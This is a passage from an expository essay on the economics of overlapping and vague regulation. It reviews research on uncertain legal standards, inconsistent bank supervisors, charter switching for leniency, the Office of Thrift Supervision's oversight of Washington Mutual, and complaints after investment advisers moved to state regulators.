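Now suppose the law requires "reasonable care", and the firm knows only that a court will set the standard somewhere between 45 and 55, with every value equally likely. A firm that takes 50 units of care has an even chance of paying the penalty, so it expects to spend 80 in all. Each further unit costs 1 but cuts the chance of a penalty by ten percentage points, which lowers the expected penalty by 6. The firm therefore takes 55 units, which cost 55 and remove the risk of a penalty.

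If the court might instead set the standard anywhere between 0 and 100, each extra unit of care reduces the chance of a penalty by only one percentage point. That saves the firm 0.6 on average, less than the unit costs, so the firm takes no care and pays the 60. The average standard is still 50 and the penalty hasn't changed, but the greater vagueness has moved the firm from too much care to none.

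As the range widens around 50, the firm takes more and more care until the range runs from 40 to 60. At that point full safety costs 60, the same as the penalty, and any further widening makes the firm abruptly give up.

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) proved that this can happen under much more general conditions. One of its examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. An unclear standard gives the railway some chance of escaping liability however careless it is, which weakens its reason to take care. But each extra precaution also improves its chance of satisfying the court, which strengthens that reason. Either effect can be larger, even if courts are equally likely to err in both directions. Firms that dislike risk tend to take more care.

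The result depends heavily on whether the penalty is flat or graduated. Under a flat fine, a firm that falls just short of the standard pays as much as one that did nothing, so firms take more care than the standard requires if they can afford to. Calfee and Craswell show that the incentive to take too much care disappears if the penalty starts at zero and rises with the additional harm done, leaving only the risk of too little care. The table below compares the flat penalty of 60 with a graduated penalty of 1.2 for each unit by which the firm falls short. A firm that takes no care against a standard of 50 pays 60 under either.

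| What the firm knows about the standard | Care taken, flat penalty | Care taken, graduated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It is between 45 and 55 | 55 | 47 |
| It is between 0 and 100 | 0 | 17 |

Economists have often recommended raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape, so that the penalty doubles if half escape. Calfee and Craswell find that this works for graduated penalties but generally not for flat ones. In the example, a firm taking 50 units of care has an even chance of falling short, and a graduated penalty of 2 per unit, twice the cost of care, would bring it back to exactly 50 under either range. Doubling the flat penalty from 60 to 120 would make the firm jump from no care to 100 units under the wide range, double the average standard. An agency with only flat fines and a very vague term may have no penalty that produces sensible behaviour.

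Firms do not always want the law to be clearer. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov use the example of a livestock business under the Clean Water Act. Regulators can require a small operation to get a permit and write a waste plan if they find it a "significant contributor of pollutants". The owner has to decide how much waste to capture without knowing what regulators will consider significant. But if regulators concentrate on the worst offenders, more vagueness harms the owner, because it raises the chance of falling far enough short of the standard to attract enforcement, while greatly exceeding the standard earns no reward.

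The reverse holds where a firm needs advance approval from a cautious regulator, who approves only proposals that clearly exceed what the law requires. The firm gains if the regulator reads the law as undemanding, which greater vagueness makes more likely. A very demanding reading does the firm no more harm than one just strict enough to block the proposal, since it is refused either way. Baker and Raskolnikov think this helps explain why large companies facing penalties after the fact will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. An industry that depends on advance approvals has less reason to ask for clarity.

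### Predictions about consistency, arbitrage and crackdowns

The volunteer's dilemma predicts inconsistent enforcement even where agencies agree on the law and favour no firm. If there are two agencies and bringing a case costs 40% of the value each places on enforcement, a violation has a 36% chance of drawing two cases, a 48% chance of drawing one and a 16% chance of drawing none. One lender could therefore face two cases while an identical lender faces none, purely by chance.

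Vague standards make consistency harder to measure as well as harder to achieve. A firm that expects a range slightly narrower than 40 to 60 takes nearly 60 units of care, and a firm that expects one slightly wider takes none. Even if the two firms were alike before the law took effect, an inspector who now treats them differently is responding to a real difference in conduct. Equal treatment does not prove that an arrangement works, either. Two agencies that compete for the same banks end up equally strict, at 7 in the example, because a stricter agency would lose banks to the other.

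Arbitrage should be most common where firms can easily switch agencies and can tell in advance which is more lenient. Vague terms make leniency harder to judge from the law alone, so firms will look at how each agency has treated others. Firms that need every agency's approval cannot choose among them, but they may redesign a product or move it abroad so that fewer approvals apply. In the car park model, reducing the number of approvals from five to two doubles the activity that goes ahead, so firms have a considerable incentive to avoid approvals.

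None of these models follows events over time, so they can represent a crackdown only as a jump from one outcome to another. Suppose a scandal makes a case four times as valuable to each of two agencies, so that the cost of bringing it falls from 40% of its value to 10%. Although the statute is the same, the chance that neither agency acts drops from 16% to 1%, and the chance that both act rises from 36% to 81%. Vagueness can make the jump worse. If an agency has seldom used a vague power, the expected penalty is low and many firms will sensibly have taken no care to comply, so when the agency does start enforcing, it will find violations almost everywhere.

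These predictions depend more on what agencies gain from acting than on how many agencies share the field. The free-riding result assumes that an agency benefits equally from a case whoever brings it. If an agency gets credit only for its own cases, it has no reason to leave them to others, and two agencies will both pursue the same firm whenever the credit exceeds the cost. The race for banks likewise depends on the surplus that each new bank brings. Anyone judging a real arrangement therefore needs to know how the agencies get their budgets and what earns them praise or blame. For vague terms, the predictions depend on how wide a range firms consider possible and whether penalties rise gradually or all at once. Penalties are usually set out in the statute, but the width of the range is much harder to observe, and the spread of past decisions under the same term gives only a rough idea of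 it.

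## Do regulators who share a field treat firms alike, and what does it cost when they do not?

From the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors took turns examining thousands of the same American banks, using the same rating scale. Researchers could therefore compare how two regulators judged the same firm, which is seldom possible.

### The bank rotation

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares supervisors who take turns examining the same banks. Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A 1 or 2 means few concerns, and anything higher means moderate to extreme ones. The overall rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow from the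 Federal Reserve, and whether regulators let it open branches or merge.

Banks choose their charters, so simply comparing state and federal banks would be misleading. The rotation of state and federal supervisors at the same bank avoids this problem. The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to spare state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year. Under the system that followed, the two supervisors alternated every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve for its member banks and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest.

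The examination schedule did not depend on the bank's health. A bank could get worse between a state examination and the next federal one, but across thousands of banks this should happen about as often as the reverse. If one supervisor's ratings are still consistently worse, the difference comes from how that supervisor rates banks.

The sample covers 45,102 examinations of 6,626 mostly small banks from 1996 to 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation, so these banks were fairly healthy.

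On a five-point scale, federal supervisors' ratings were 0.095 points worse on average. Because a bank's rating rarely changes, even this small gap equals about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. The gap was widest for management (0.119), which depends most on the examiner's judgement, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

| Rating changes | Federal share | State share |
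|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| Downgrades, all banks | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse, all banks | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades, all banks | 45% | 55% |

According to the paper's abstract, federal supervisors downgraded banks "almost twice as frequently" as state supervisors. The ratio is nearer 1.6 for all banks, though it is 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors also partly offset the federal strictness. In a typical sequence, the average rating worsened by 0.07 points at a federal examination and improved by 0.05 at the next state examination.

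Under federal supervisors, banks reported slightly more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing their accounts for inspection. If so, the real difference in strictness may be larger than the ratings show. Lending grew at about the same rate under both supervisors, so there was no sign that strictness restricted credit.

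### Did leniency cause bank failures?

Because the gap alone does not show which supervisor was right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at whether banks did worse where state supervisors were relatively lenient. States with a bank failure rate one standard deviation higher had a gap about 40% wider. The gap was also wider in states where more banks had ratings of 4 or 5 ("problem banks"), where banks had repaid less of their government aid from the financial crisis, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at bigger discounts. An individual bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was 40% more likely to become a problem bank.

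This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rotation, because no schedule assigned lenient supervisors to some states and strict ones to others. A local slump could make banks fail and also make state supervisors reluctant to mark them down. The measures also overlap. When Agarwal and colleagues put all four state measures into one calculation, the link with failures disappeared, but those with problem banks and asset discounts remained. The problem-bank measure also partly reflects supervisors' own opinions, because a "problem bank" is one they have rated 4 or 5. The researchers accept that a causal interpretation would need further assumptions.

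The start of the rotation provides a better test. Before it, federal and state supervisors both examined these banks in every cycle; afterwards, they alternated. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar federally chartered banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed in this way. The rotating banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points relative to the others, and their reported bad loans fell. Banks are unlikely to have become healthier because the stricter examiner came half as often, so supervision had probably become more lenient. In the theoretical case for a second inspector, that inspector's work adds to the first one's, but here a state examination replaced a federal one.

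### Why were state supervisors more lenient?

The best-supported explanation for the gap between state and federal supervisors is concern for the local economy. Closing a bank takes away local jobs and loans, which matter more to a state official than to a federal one. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and a similar drop in house price growth widened it by about 20%, so the two supervisors disagreed most when banks were in the most danger.

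A shortage of skill also seems to explain some of the gap. The gap was narrower in states that spent a larger share of their supervision budget on training and had more experienced examiners, although these effects were small and only weakly significant. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to supervised assets made a clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained the gap. It was unrelated to the number of corruption convictions among a state's officials or to the state's ranking for integrity in government. They also tested whether examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Using CVs from a networking website, they found less leniency where more examiners later moved into private finance. They took these moves as a sign that the examiners were skilled, which is reasonable, but it means they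 used the same measure as evidence for the skills explanation and against the corruption one.

State supervisors were also more lenient towards larger banks. Capture could explain this, because larger banks pay them higher fees, although none of the direct tests supports it. Larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, which could also explain the leniency.

The gap in strictness is much better established than the reasons for it. The paper's explanations changed a good deal between versions. In a first draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) tentatively suggested that banks had captured state supervisors, and found that states with more experienced examiners were more lenient. The main result hardly changed. The Federal Reserve's share of downgrades at the banks it jointly supervised went from 76% to 73%, and the FDIC's from 65% to 60%.

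### The state regulators' objections

The draft angered state regulators. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers a seven-page reply arguing that the two sets of examinations were not really separate, since state and federal staff often worked together and discussed ratings, especially before a downgrade. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made a similar point in a press article, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), saying that the difference was who signed the report and whose letterhead was on it.

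Examiners may work this way, but that does not explain the gap. Supervisors who confer should give more similar ratings, so cooperation would tend to hide a difference in strictness. The results also held when the researchers left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which state and federal examiners usually visited together.

California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, objected that a bank's condition can change between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, replied that over 15 years such changes should not keep pushing ratings in the same direction. CSBS added that regulators had often changed ratings between examinations during the financial crisis, which complicates the figures for those years. But the 2012 draft also found a smaller gap in 2000–2006.

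In the draft, the FDIC made 65% of the downgrades and 58% of the upgrades at the banks it shared, which could mean that it simply changed ratings more readily. In the 2013 version, its share of upgrades fell to 46%, so that objection now has little support.

CSBS's most persuasive objections were about what the results mean. It argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one, since local examiners may know of good reasons to be patient. It also complained that the draft had no evidence of capture, and the revised paper dropped that explanation. It objected to the paper's opening example, Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, because a federal agency alone had regulated that bank for most of its life. The rotation shows that federal supervisors were stricter than state ones with the same, mostly small, banks, but not that they were strict enough.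 It also leaves out the giant banks that taxpayers rescued in 2008.

Haraf also saw a bias, because two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks. Seru said the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper. However, CAMELS ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

### Differences between individual examiners

A bank's rating can also depend on which examiner leads the visit. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, studied banks whose examiners rotate. These banks held $6.5 trillion, about a third of the industry's assets. The study predicted each rating from the bank's observable characteristics and treated any difference between the actual and predicted rating as the examiner's discretion. Some of that discretion is useful, since an examiner may notice a problem that isn't in the accounts. But because examiners rotate, each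 should see a similar mix of hidden problems, so an examiner whose ratings are regularly worse than predicted is probably just harsh.

Ratings differed from the predictions by 0.12 points on average, which is 20% more than the gap between federal and state supervisors. In simulations, a healthy bank that would otherwise have received a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse at each examination, and a 5% chance of getting a 1, because of the examiner assigned to it. For comparison, the overall chance of moving from a 2 to a 3 was 6.7%.

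To measure the effect on banks, the researchers predicted each examiner's harshness at a bank from their harshness at other banks. When a harsher examiner added a point to a bank's rating, the bank raised its capital by 24% of the median level within a year. Its loan growth fell by 0.88 standard deviations, and both effects were still present two and three years later. The rotation study found no effect on lending, but it measured a rating difference of about a tenth of a point.

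Banks also seem to guard against the risk of getting a strict examiner. In states where examiners used more discretion, banks held more capital and expanded their lending more slowly than similar banks elsewhere. This evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Calfee and Craswell's prediction that firms may take extra care when they are unsure what the law requires.

Examiners disagree partly because they give about half the weight to management, the most subjective component. They also weight the other components differently, so two examiners could agree on all six scores and still reach different overall ratings.

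More rigid rules would also have drawbacks. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had an overall rating of 3 because its management was rated 3, although every other component was rated 2. *Noisy Experts?* reports that a simple algorithm predicted banks' health less well than examiners did, but that moderate limits on examiners' discretion made ratings more informative.

The comparison was between examiners in the same state and period, who may work for different agencies, so the federal-state gap may explain some of the variation, but probably not all of it. Seru, who worked on both studies, acknowledged in the 2012 press article that even examiners in a single agency see things differently. Putting one agency in charge would therefore not guarantee that similar banks received similar ratings.

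### Measuring what fragmentation costs firms

Banks in the rotation usually dealt with one examining agency at a time, but many firms have to satisfy several regulators at once. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) tried to measure what that costs using the Federal Register, where the US government publishes proposed rules, final rules and notices every working day.

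Software sorted the Register's text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, based on which words tend to appear together. For each topic and year, the researchers calculated each agency's share of the words, squared the shares and subtracted their sum from 1 to get a fragmentation score. If one agency writes everything on a topic, the score is 0. If two agencies write 75% and 25% of it, the score is 1 − (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.375. Five agencies with equal shares give 0.8. Nuclear materials was among the least fragmented topics, while government purchasing from small businesses scored about 0.95.

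A firm's score depends on how much of its annual report concerns each topic. If half the report is about a topic that scores 0.375 and half about one that scores 0.8, the firm scores about 0.59. Financial firms tend to score highly because many agencies share the few topics they deal with.

The scores seem to capture some of what firms experience, since high-scoring firms appear in the Register in connection with a wider range of agencies. But a high score does not necessarily mean shared jurisdiction, because two agencies can write at length about the same topic while regulating different firms.

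The researchers then examined how public companies fared in the year after their scores changed. The table shows the 2022 draft's results for a rise of one standard deviation in the score.

| Outcome | Change in the following year |
|---|---|
| Overheads relative to assets | Up by 3.8% of a standard deviation |
| Productivity | Down by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by 4.7–5.0% of a standard deviation |
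| Sales growth | 4.2% slower |
| Asset growth | 5.7% slower |
| Newly listed competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Competitors leaving the firm's market | 8.6% more |

These effects are small compared with the differences between firms, but the extra overheads (selling, general and administrative costs) come to about $1 a year for every $100 of assets. Firms also hired more people, probably to deal with the extra requirements. The volume of regulation, by contrast, had little relation to productivity.

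A firm whose score rose had about six fewer close competitors a year later. The median firm had 26. The final article, published in 2025, also reports that small firms in particular became more likely to leave. One would expect this if dealing with another agency costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one.

These results come from comparing a firm with itself over time, after allowing for trends in its industry. They held when the researchers excluded firms that had changed their line of business. According to a 2026 summary of *Regulatory Fragmentation*, the team also matched firms to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the results were not due to chance. But nothing like the banks' examination schedule determined which firms faced more agencies, so something else that changed along with a firm's topics could still account for part of the effect. In the 2022 draft, the researchers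 say they wanted to study sudden shocks to fragmentation but found none large enough.

### Duplication or inconsistency?

Two agencies might ask a factory for the same pollution figures on two forms, which is duplication. If one wants metric units and the other imperial, the requirements are also inconsistent, and the factory has more work to do. Kalmenovitz and colleagues distinguished duplication from inconsistency by looking at documents that agencies had written jointly, assuming that joint authors rarely contradict each other. The costs of fragmentation were lower for firms whose reports dealt mainly with topics covered in these joint documents, and they concluded that inconsistency matters more than duplication.

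Their figures for overheads only partly support this. The estimated effect of fragmentation was 0.545 in general and 0.432 for firms that dealt mainly with topics on which agencies wrote jointly, a reduction of about a fifth. If joint writing removed all inconsistency, the remaining four-fifths would have to come from duplication or something else. The method is too rough for an exact split, because these firms also dealt with topics on which agencies wrote separately. The safer conclusion is that joint rules reduce the cost of fragmentation to firms but leave a substantial cost in place.

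### What the cost figures leave out

The study measures costs to firms but not benefits to the public. If a second agency catches pollution that the first missed, the polluter's costs rise and its profits fall, as in the table, but its neighbours breathe cleaner air. The figures therefore cannot show whether fragmentation does more harm than good. They also cover only public companies and federal agencies, so they exclude overlaps between state and federal regulators like those in the bank rotation.

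Firms spent less on lobbying when their regulation became more fragmented, which may benefit the public. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that firms no longer know where to direct their efforts, and the 2026 summary takes this as a sign of less regulatory capture. It fits Freeman and Rossi's argument that an industry finds it harder to win over several agencies than one. But firms could also be spending less because they have given up on getting bad rules fixed.

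Whatever Congress intended, officials may have a career incentive to add to the fragmentation by entering fields that another agency already covers. According to the same summary, federal employees were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its core expertise.

### Fragmentation and takeovers

In a newer study, Iftekhar Hasan, Ming Gu, Dongxu Li and Hui Hu report that a firm was about 21.7% less likely to become a takeover target when its oversight was one standard deviation more fragmented (*The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). They think buyers find such firms hard to value. The firms' share prices and profits were more volatile, and analysts disagreed more about their future earnings. The effect was strongest for cash deals, in which the buyer takes on all the risk, and for deals across state lines.

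When buyers did go ahead, the stock market reacted more favourably to these targets than to others. Hasan and colleagues infer that fragmentation screens out weak deals. They may be right, but the stronger market reaction does not show that investors gain overall, because some of the abandoned deals may have been worthwhile too. Nor does it show whether customers benefit, because a takeover can be good for shareholders and still reduce competition.

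To test for cause and effect, the researchers used Donald Trump's election in 2016, after which fragmentation fell sharply. The likelihood of attracting a buyer rose more for firms that had faced the most fragmentation than for other firms. But regulation as a whole was also shrinking. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that the volume of rules, proposed rules and notices in the Federal Register dropped markedly from 2017. Buyers may have returned because these firms had fewer agencies to deal with, or because buyers expected less regulation from every agency.

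## Do firms choose the more lenient regulator?

An American bank chooses its supervisor when it chooses its charter, the licence to operate as a bank. It can apply for a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, or a state charter from a state banking department. As Rosen describes, a state-chartered bank also chooses between two federal supervisors by deciding whether to join the Federal Reserve System. Until 2011, firms that specialised in home loans could instead get a thrift charter from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

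| Charter | Main supervisors | Who charges for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | State department and Federal Reserve | State department, in most states |
| Other state bank | State department and FDIC | State department, in most states |
| Federal thrift (until 2011) | OTS | OTS |

A sound bank can move to a new chartering authority without approval from its current one (Rezende, 2014, *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*). The new authority is supposed to turn away unsound banks and those facing serious enforcement action.

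Fees give supervisors a financial reason to keep the banks they oversee. National banks' fees cover almost all of the OCC's budget, so it loses income whenever one leaves. State departments generally charge less, partly because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC help to supervise state banks without charging them, and many states advertise the saving. An agency that loses a bank also has less work to do, but it can't cut its examination staff immediately, so in the short run its costs fall by much less than its income.

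### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, in response to the savings and loan crisis, to charter and supervise thrifts. It became the standard example of a regulator that firms chose for its leniency, largely because of Countrywide Financial, one of the biggest American mortgage lenders.

Countrywide's national bank became a thrift on 12 March 2007. The trade publication National Mortgage News quoted Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, as saying that the change aligned its supervision with "our strategic objectives". The economist Dean Baker wrote that Countrywide made the change to get less scrutiny of its lending.

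Both explanations are plausible. A mortgage company might well want a supervisor that specialises in mortgages. Countrywide also said it wanted a single main regulator, according to National Mortgage News. The OTS took over supervision of its bank from the OCC and of its parent company from the Federal Reserve. This reduced duplication for Countrywide, but no other supervisor was then likely to notice what the OTS missed. The switch does not explain how Countrywide got into trouble, because the company had already built up its subprime lending (home loans to riskier borrowers).

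Washington Mutual's case is much better documented, although the bank had been under the OTS for years and did not switch. With more than $300 billion in assets, it was the largest thrift the OTS supervised. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reported that the fees the bank paid made up a significant part of the agency's budget.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that OTS examiners repeatedly identified significant problems with Washington Mutual's lending and risk management from 2004 to 2008. They identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach. The bank promised to fix the problems and didn't, but the examiners' superiors took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

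The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits and had the power to examine the bank. It tried to use that power every year from 2005 to 2008, and the OTS resisted. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC needed the OTS's permission to review information at the bank, and to get that permission the FDIC had to show that the bank posed a high risk. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) called this logic circular, since the FDIC needed the information to work out how risky the bank was. The OTS eventually allowed more access but limited the FDIC's review of home loan files.

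The agencies also disagreed about the bank's CAMELS rating, a five-point score on which 1 is best. The OTS rated the bank satisfactory until 2008, then lowered it to 3. The FDIC thought it deserved a 4, and the OTS accepted that rating seven days before it closed the bank on 25 September 2008. According to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, the FDIC arranged a sale to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion, at no loss to the deposit insurance fund.

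The OTS's ratings also helped set Washington Mutual's deposit insurance premium. FDIC regulations tied premiums to a bank's capital and its main supervisor's ratings, so the premium did not rise even though the FDIC's own monitoring had found growing risks. After statutory limits and credits, the bank paid $51 million of the $215.6 million in premiums assessed for 2003 to 2008. IndyMac, another thrift supervised by the OTS, did cost the insurance fund money when it failed. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General put the cost at 24% of the fund's balance.

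Fees may not fully explain the OTS's leniency, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the OTS treated banks as "constituents". The FDIC charged Washington Mutual no supervision fees and was also slow to act. It did not challenge the bank's overall rating until 2008, and then decided against using its own enforcement powers because of the procedural steps involved. Its limited access to information explains some of this delay, but probably not all of it.

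The insurance group AIG came under the OTS because it owned a small savings bank, which made the OTS the supervisor of the parent company as well. AIG sold protection against losses on securities without having to set aside capital to cover possible claims. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that the government ultimately committed more than $180 billion to AIG's rescue. This is evidence that the OTS was a poor supervisor for such a complex group, but not that AIG owned a savings bank to get lenient supervision.

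Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and most of its work passed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011. This left firms with one fewer regulator to choose from, but commercial banks could still change regulators by switching between national and state charters.

### What happens to ratings after a switch?

Rezende studied whether banks benefit from switching charters, using examinations from 1993 to 2012 of commercial banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. The table compares banks that had switched charters in the previous year with those that had not.

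| Outcome at the next examination | Kept charter | Switched charter |
|---|---|---|
| Originally national banks: rated 3 or worse | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Originally state banks: rated 3 or worse | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| National banks previously rated 3: upgraded | About a third | About two-thirds |
| State banks previously rated 3: upgraded | About a third | Half |

These figures alone do not show favouritism. Supervisors are meant to accept only sound banks, so switchers would look better than other banks even without favouritism. Banks may also move to the supervisor whose ordinary standards suit them. The difference remained after controlling for size, finances, state and year. Switching from a national to a state charter was associated with a fall from 12% to 5% in the chance of a rating of 3 or worse, and switching the other way with a fall from 13% to 4%.

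To get closer to cause and effect, Rezende used the fees that authorities charge banks. New York's fee, for example, jumps when a bank reaches $50 million in assets, so two equally healthy banks just above and below that size can have different reasons to prefer a national charter. Rezende calculated what each bank would pay each authority from its assets alone, so that its rating could not affect the figure. This helped isolate switches prompted by fees. Switching raised the chance of a rating of 1 or 2 to almost 100%, compared with about 87–88% for banks that did not switch.

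Banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous. Ratings improved both for banks that moved from the OCC to state supervisors and for banks that moved the other way. This pattern fits better with supervisors being lenient toward newcomers than with state supervisors simply being more lenient than the OCC.

They need not be doing so on purpose, however. Vineyard Bank got a rating of 2 from the OCC before moving to a national charter in 2006. An OCC official later said the agency had not known of some steps the bank's previous supervisors had taken to deal with its problems. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in August 2007 with a rating of 2. The OCC did not examine it fully until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last full examination, and then rated it 5. Both banks failed in 2009. A switch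 can therefore help a weak bank simply because information gets lost or examinations come late.

Colonial Bank's switch of regulator looks more like deliberate arbitrage. The OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank in 2008 when it moved to a state charter, and the OCC believed the bank left for that reason. Colonial failed the next year.

Some of Rezende's other evidence is less favourable to the idea that banks gain by switching regulators. Top-rated state banks that stayed with their state regulator were about twice as likely to keep that rating as those that moved to a national charter, although nearly all of those that moved still got a 1 or 2. Rezende also had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to all 20 years. The study left out larger banks because fees matter less to their choices, so it doesn't show how supervisors treat a newcomer the size of Countrywide.

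Most of the examinations also took place before regulators tightened the rules. In 2009 the FFIEC, a council of federal bank supervisors, said that charter conversions must not undermine "current or prospective supervisory actions". Dodd-Frank then restricted conversions by troubled banks, and the agencies issued guidance on how they would apply the restrictions (Federal Reserve, *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks*, 2012). These measures should make it harder for a bank to escape an existing penalty, but they are less likely to stop one that leaves before its supervisor has decided to act.

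### Switching for other reasons

Many banks switch regulators for reasons that have little to do with leniency. Rezende found that banks that changed charter were more likely to have had a recent merger, which can bring together banks with different charters. Managers who moved their banks from national to state charters often said that lower fees mattered.

Since the financial crisis, most switches have been by small banks moving to state charters, according to the Richmond Fed. It quotes the law professor Arthur Wilmarth, who says a state regulator is more likely than the OCC to answer a small bank's phone call. This fits Rosen's suggestion that banks may want a supervisor who understands their business. But state supervisors were also more lenient in the rotation study, so a bank that moves for better service may also get gentler ratings.

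A bank may also switch charters to come under a different law, whatever it thinks of the supervisor. Bank Director, a trade publication, describes a 2023 Colorado law under which banks chartered in other states would have to follow Colorado's interest rate caps when lending to its residents. A consultant it quotes says this gives consumer lenders a strong incentive to prefer a national charter. Switching for that reason is still arbitrage, but it does not mean the OCC is a more lenient supervisor.

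### When the law changes the regulator

Banks choose when to switch regulators, which is a difficulty for all of these studies. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, studied a case in which the law required firms to switch. Dodd-Frank transferred investment advisers who managed between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators at the start of 2012. Congress wanted to free the SEC to oversee hedge funds and other private funds. The advisers' legal duty to put clients first stayed the same.

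The study compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. It followed their individual advisers from 2009 to 2014 and counted those who received at least one client complaint in a year. After the transfer, the complaint rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30–40% of the average rate of 1.07% a year. Complaints across the whole sample were falling at the time, from 1.69% of advisers in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, so the firms that moved did not necessarily receive more complaints than before.

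Complaints rose most where state regulators had the fewest staff per adviser, the slowest budget growth and the lowest salaries, and at firms far from the regulator's office. If complaints had risen because state regulators were better at encouraging clients to come forward, they should have risen most where regulators had the most resources. The increase also came mainly from firms serving less wealthy and probably less sophisticated clients. These clients were unlikely to have noticed that oversight had weakened, so they probably weren't watching their advisers more closely because of it.

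Comparing the firms with advisers of similar size in Wyoming and New York, who stayed under the SEC, gave similar results. Complaints also fell at firms that returned to the SEC because their assets had grown. Charoenwong and colleagues conclude that weaker oversight led advisers to breach their duties to clients more often. They accept that their estimate of the effect's size is only suggestive, because the SEC's workload also changed and the firms that stayed with it are not a perfect comparison.

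This study shows that clients can suffer when a firm gets a weaker regulator, even under identical rules. It is not a study of arbitrage, because these firms did not choose to move. The states had not had to compete for them, which suggests that the states were weaker because they lacked resources. A firm looking for leniency could therefore find it at an underfunded agency that isn't trying to attract firms.

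### Does overlap cause arbitrage?

In *Fixing the Fracture* (2025), published by Stanford's SIEPR, Amit Seru, who worked on the rotation study, blames overlapping jurisdictions for inconsistent enforcement and arbitrage. Many experts and legislators said much the same after 2008. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, argue that the cause was too little overlap. A bank could escape a strict supervisor because only one agency, or one set of agencies, supervised it at a time. If several agencies had supervised every bank whatever its charter, a bank could not have escaped the others by choosing a lenient one.

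Part of this disagreement is about what "overlap" means. If it includes an arrangement in which either of two agencies could supervise a bank but only the one the bank chooses does, both sides are describing the same system. They disagree about whether the remedy is to remove the bank's choice of supervisor or to add a supervisor it cannot escape.

Countrywide's switch supports Camacho and Glicksman's argument because it reduced the number of main supervisors from two to one. The rotation study also supports it, since ratings became more generous after state and federal supervisors began taking turns examining banks, instead of both examining them in every cycle. In theory, a permanent second supervisor can limit a race to the bottom. If an insurer held every bank to a strictness of 9 out of 10, two chartering agencies would gain little by lowering their own standards to 7 to compete with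 each other.

Washington Mutual is a harder case for Camacho and Glicksman, because it already had a second supervisor in the FDIC. The FDIC insured the bank regardless of its charter and had powers of its own, but it needed the OTS's permission to look at the bank's records, and the premiums it charged depended on the OTS's ratings. Although the two agencies overlapped in law, the more lenient OTS controlled most of what the FDIC could see. Camacho and Glicksman's remedy would have needed a second supervisor with its own access to the bank and fewer procedural obstacles to acting alone.

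In the adviser study, about 87% of the individual advisers were also registered as brokers, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, oversaw them in that role before and after the transfer. Complaints nonetheless rose more at firms with more of these dual-registered advisers. An overseer that enforces a different duty may therefore be a poor substitute for the one removed. The result does not show that a second overseer is useless, because FINRA held brokers to a weaker standard than the duty advisers owed their clients, and dual registration creates conflicts of interest.

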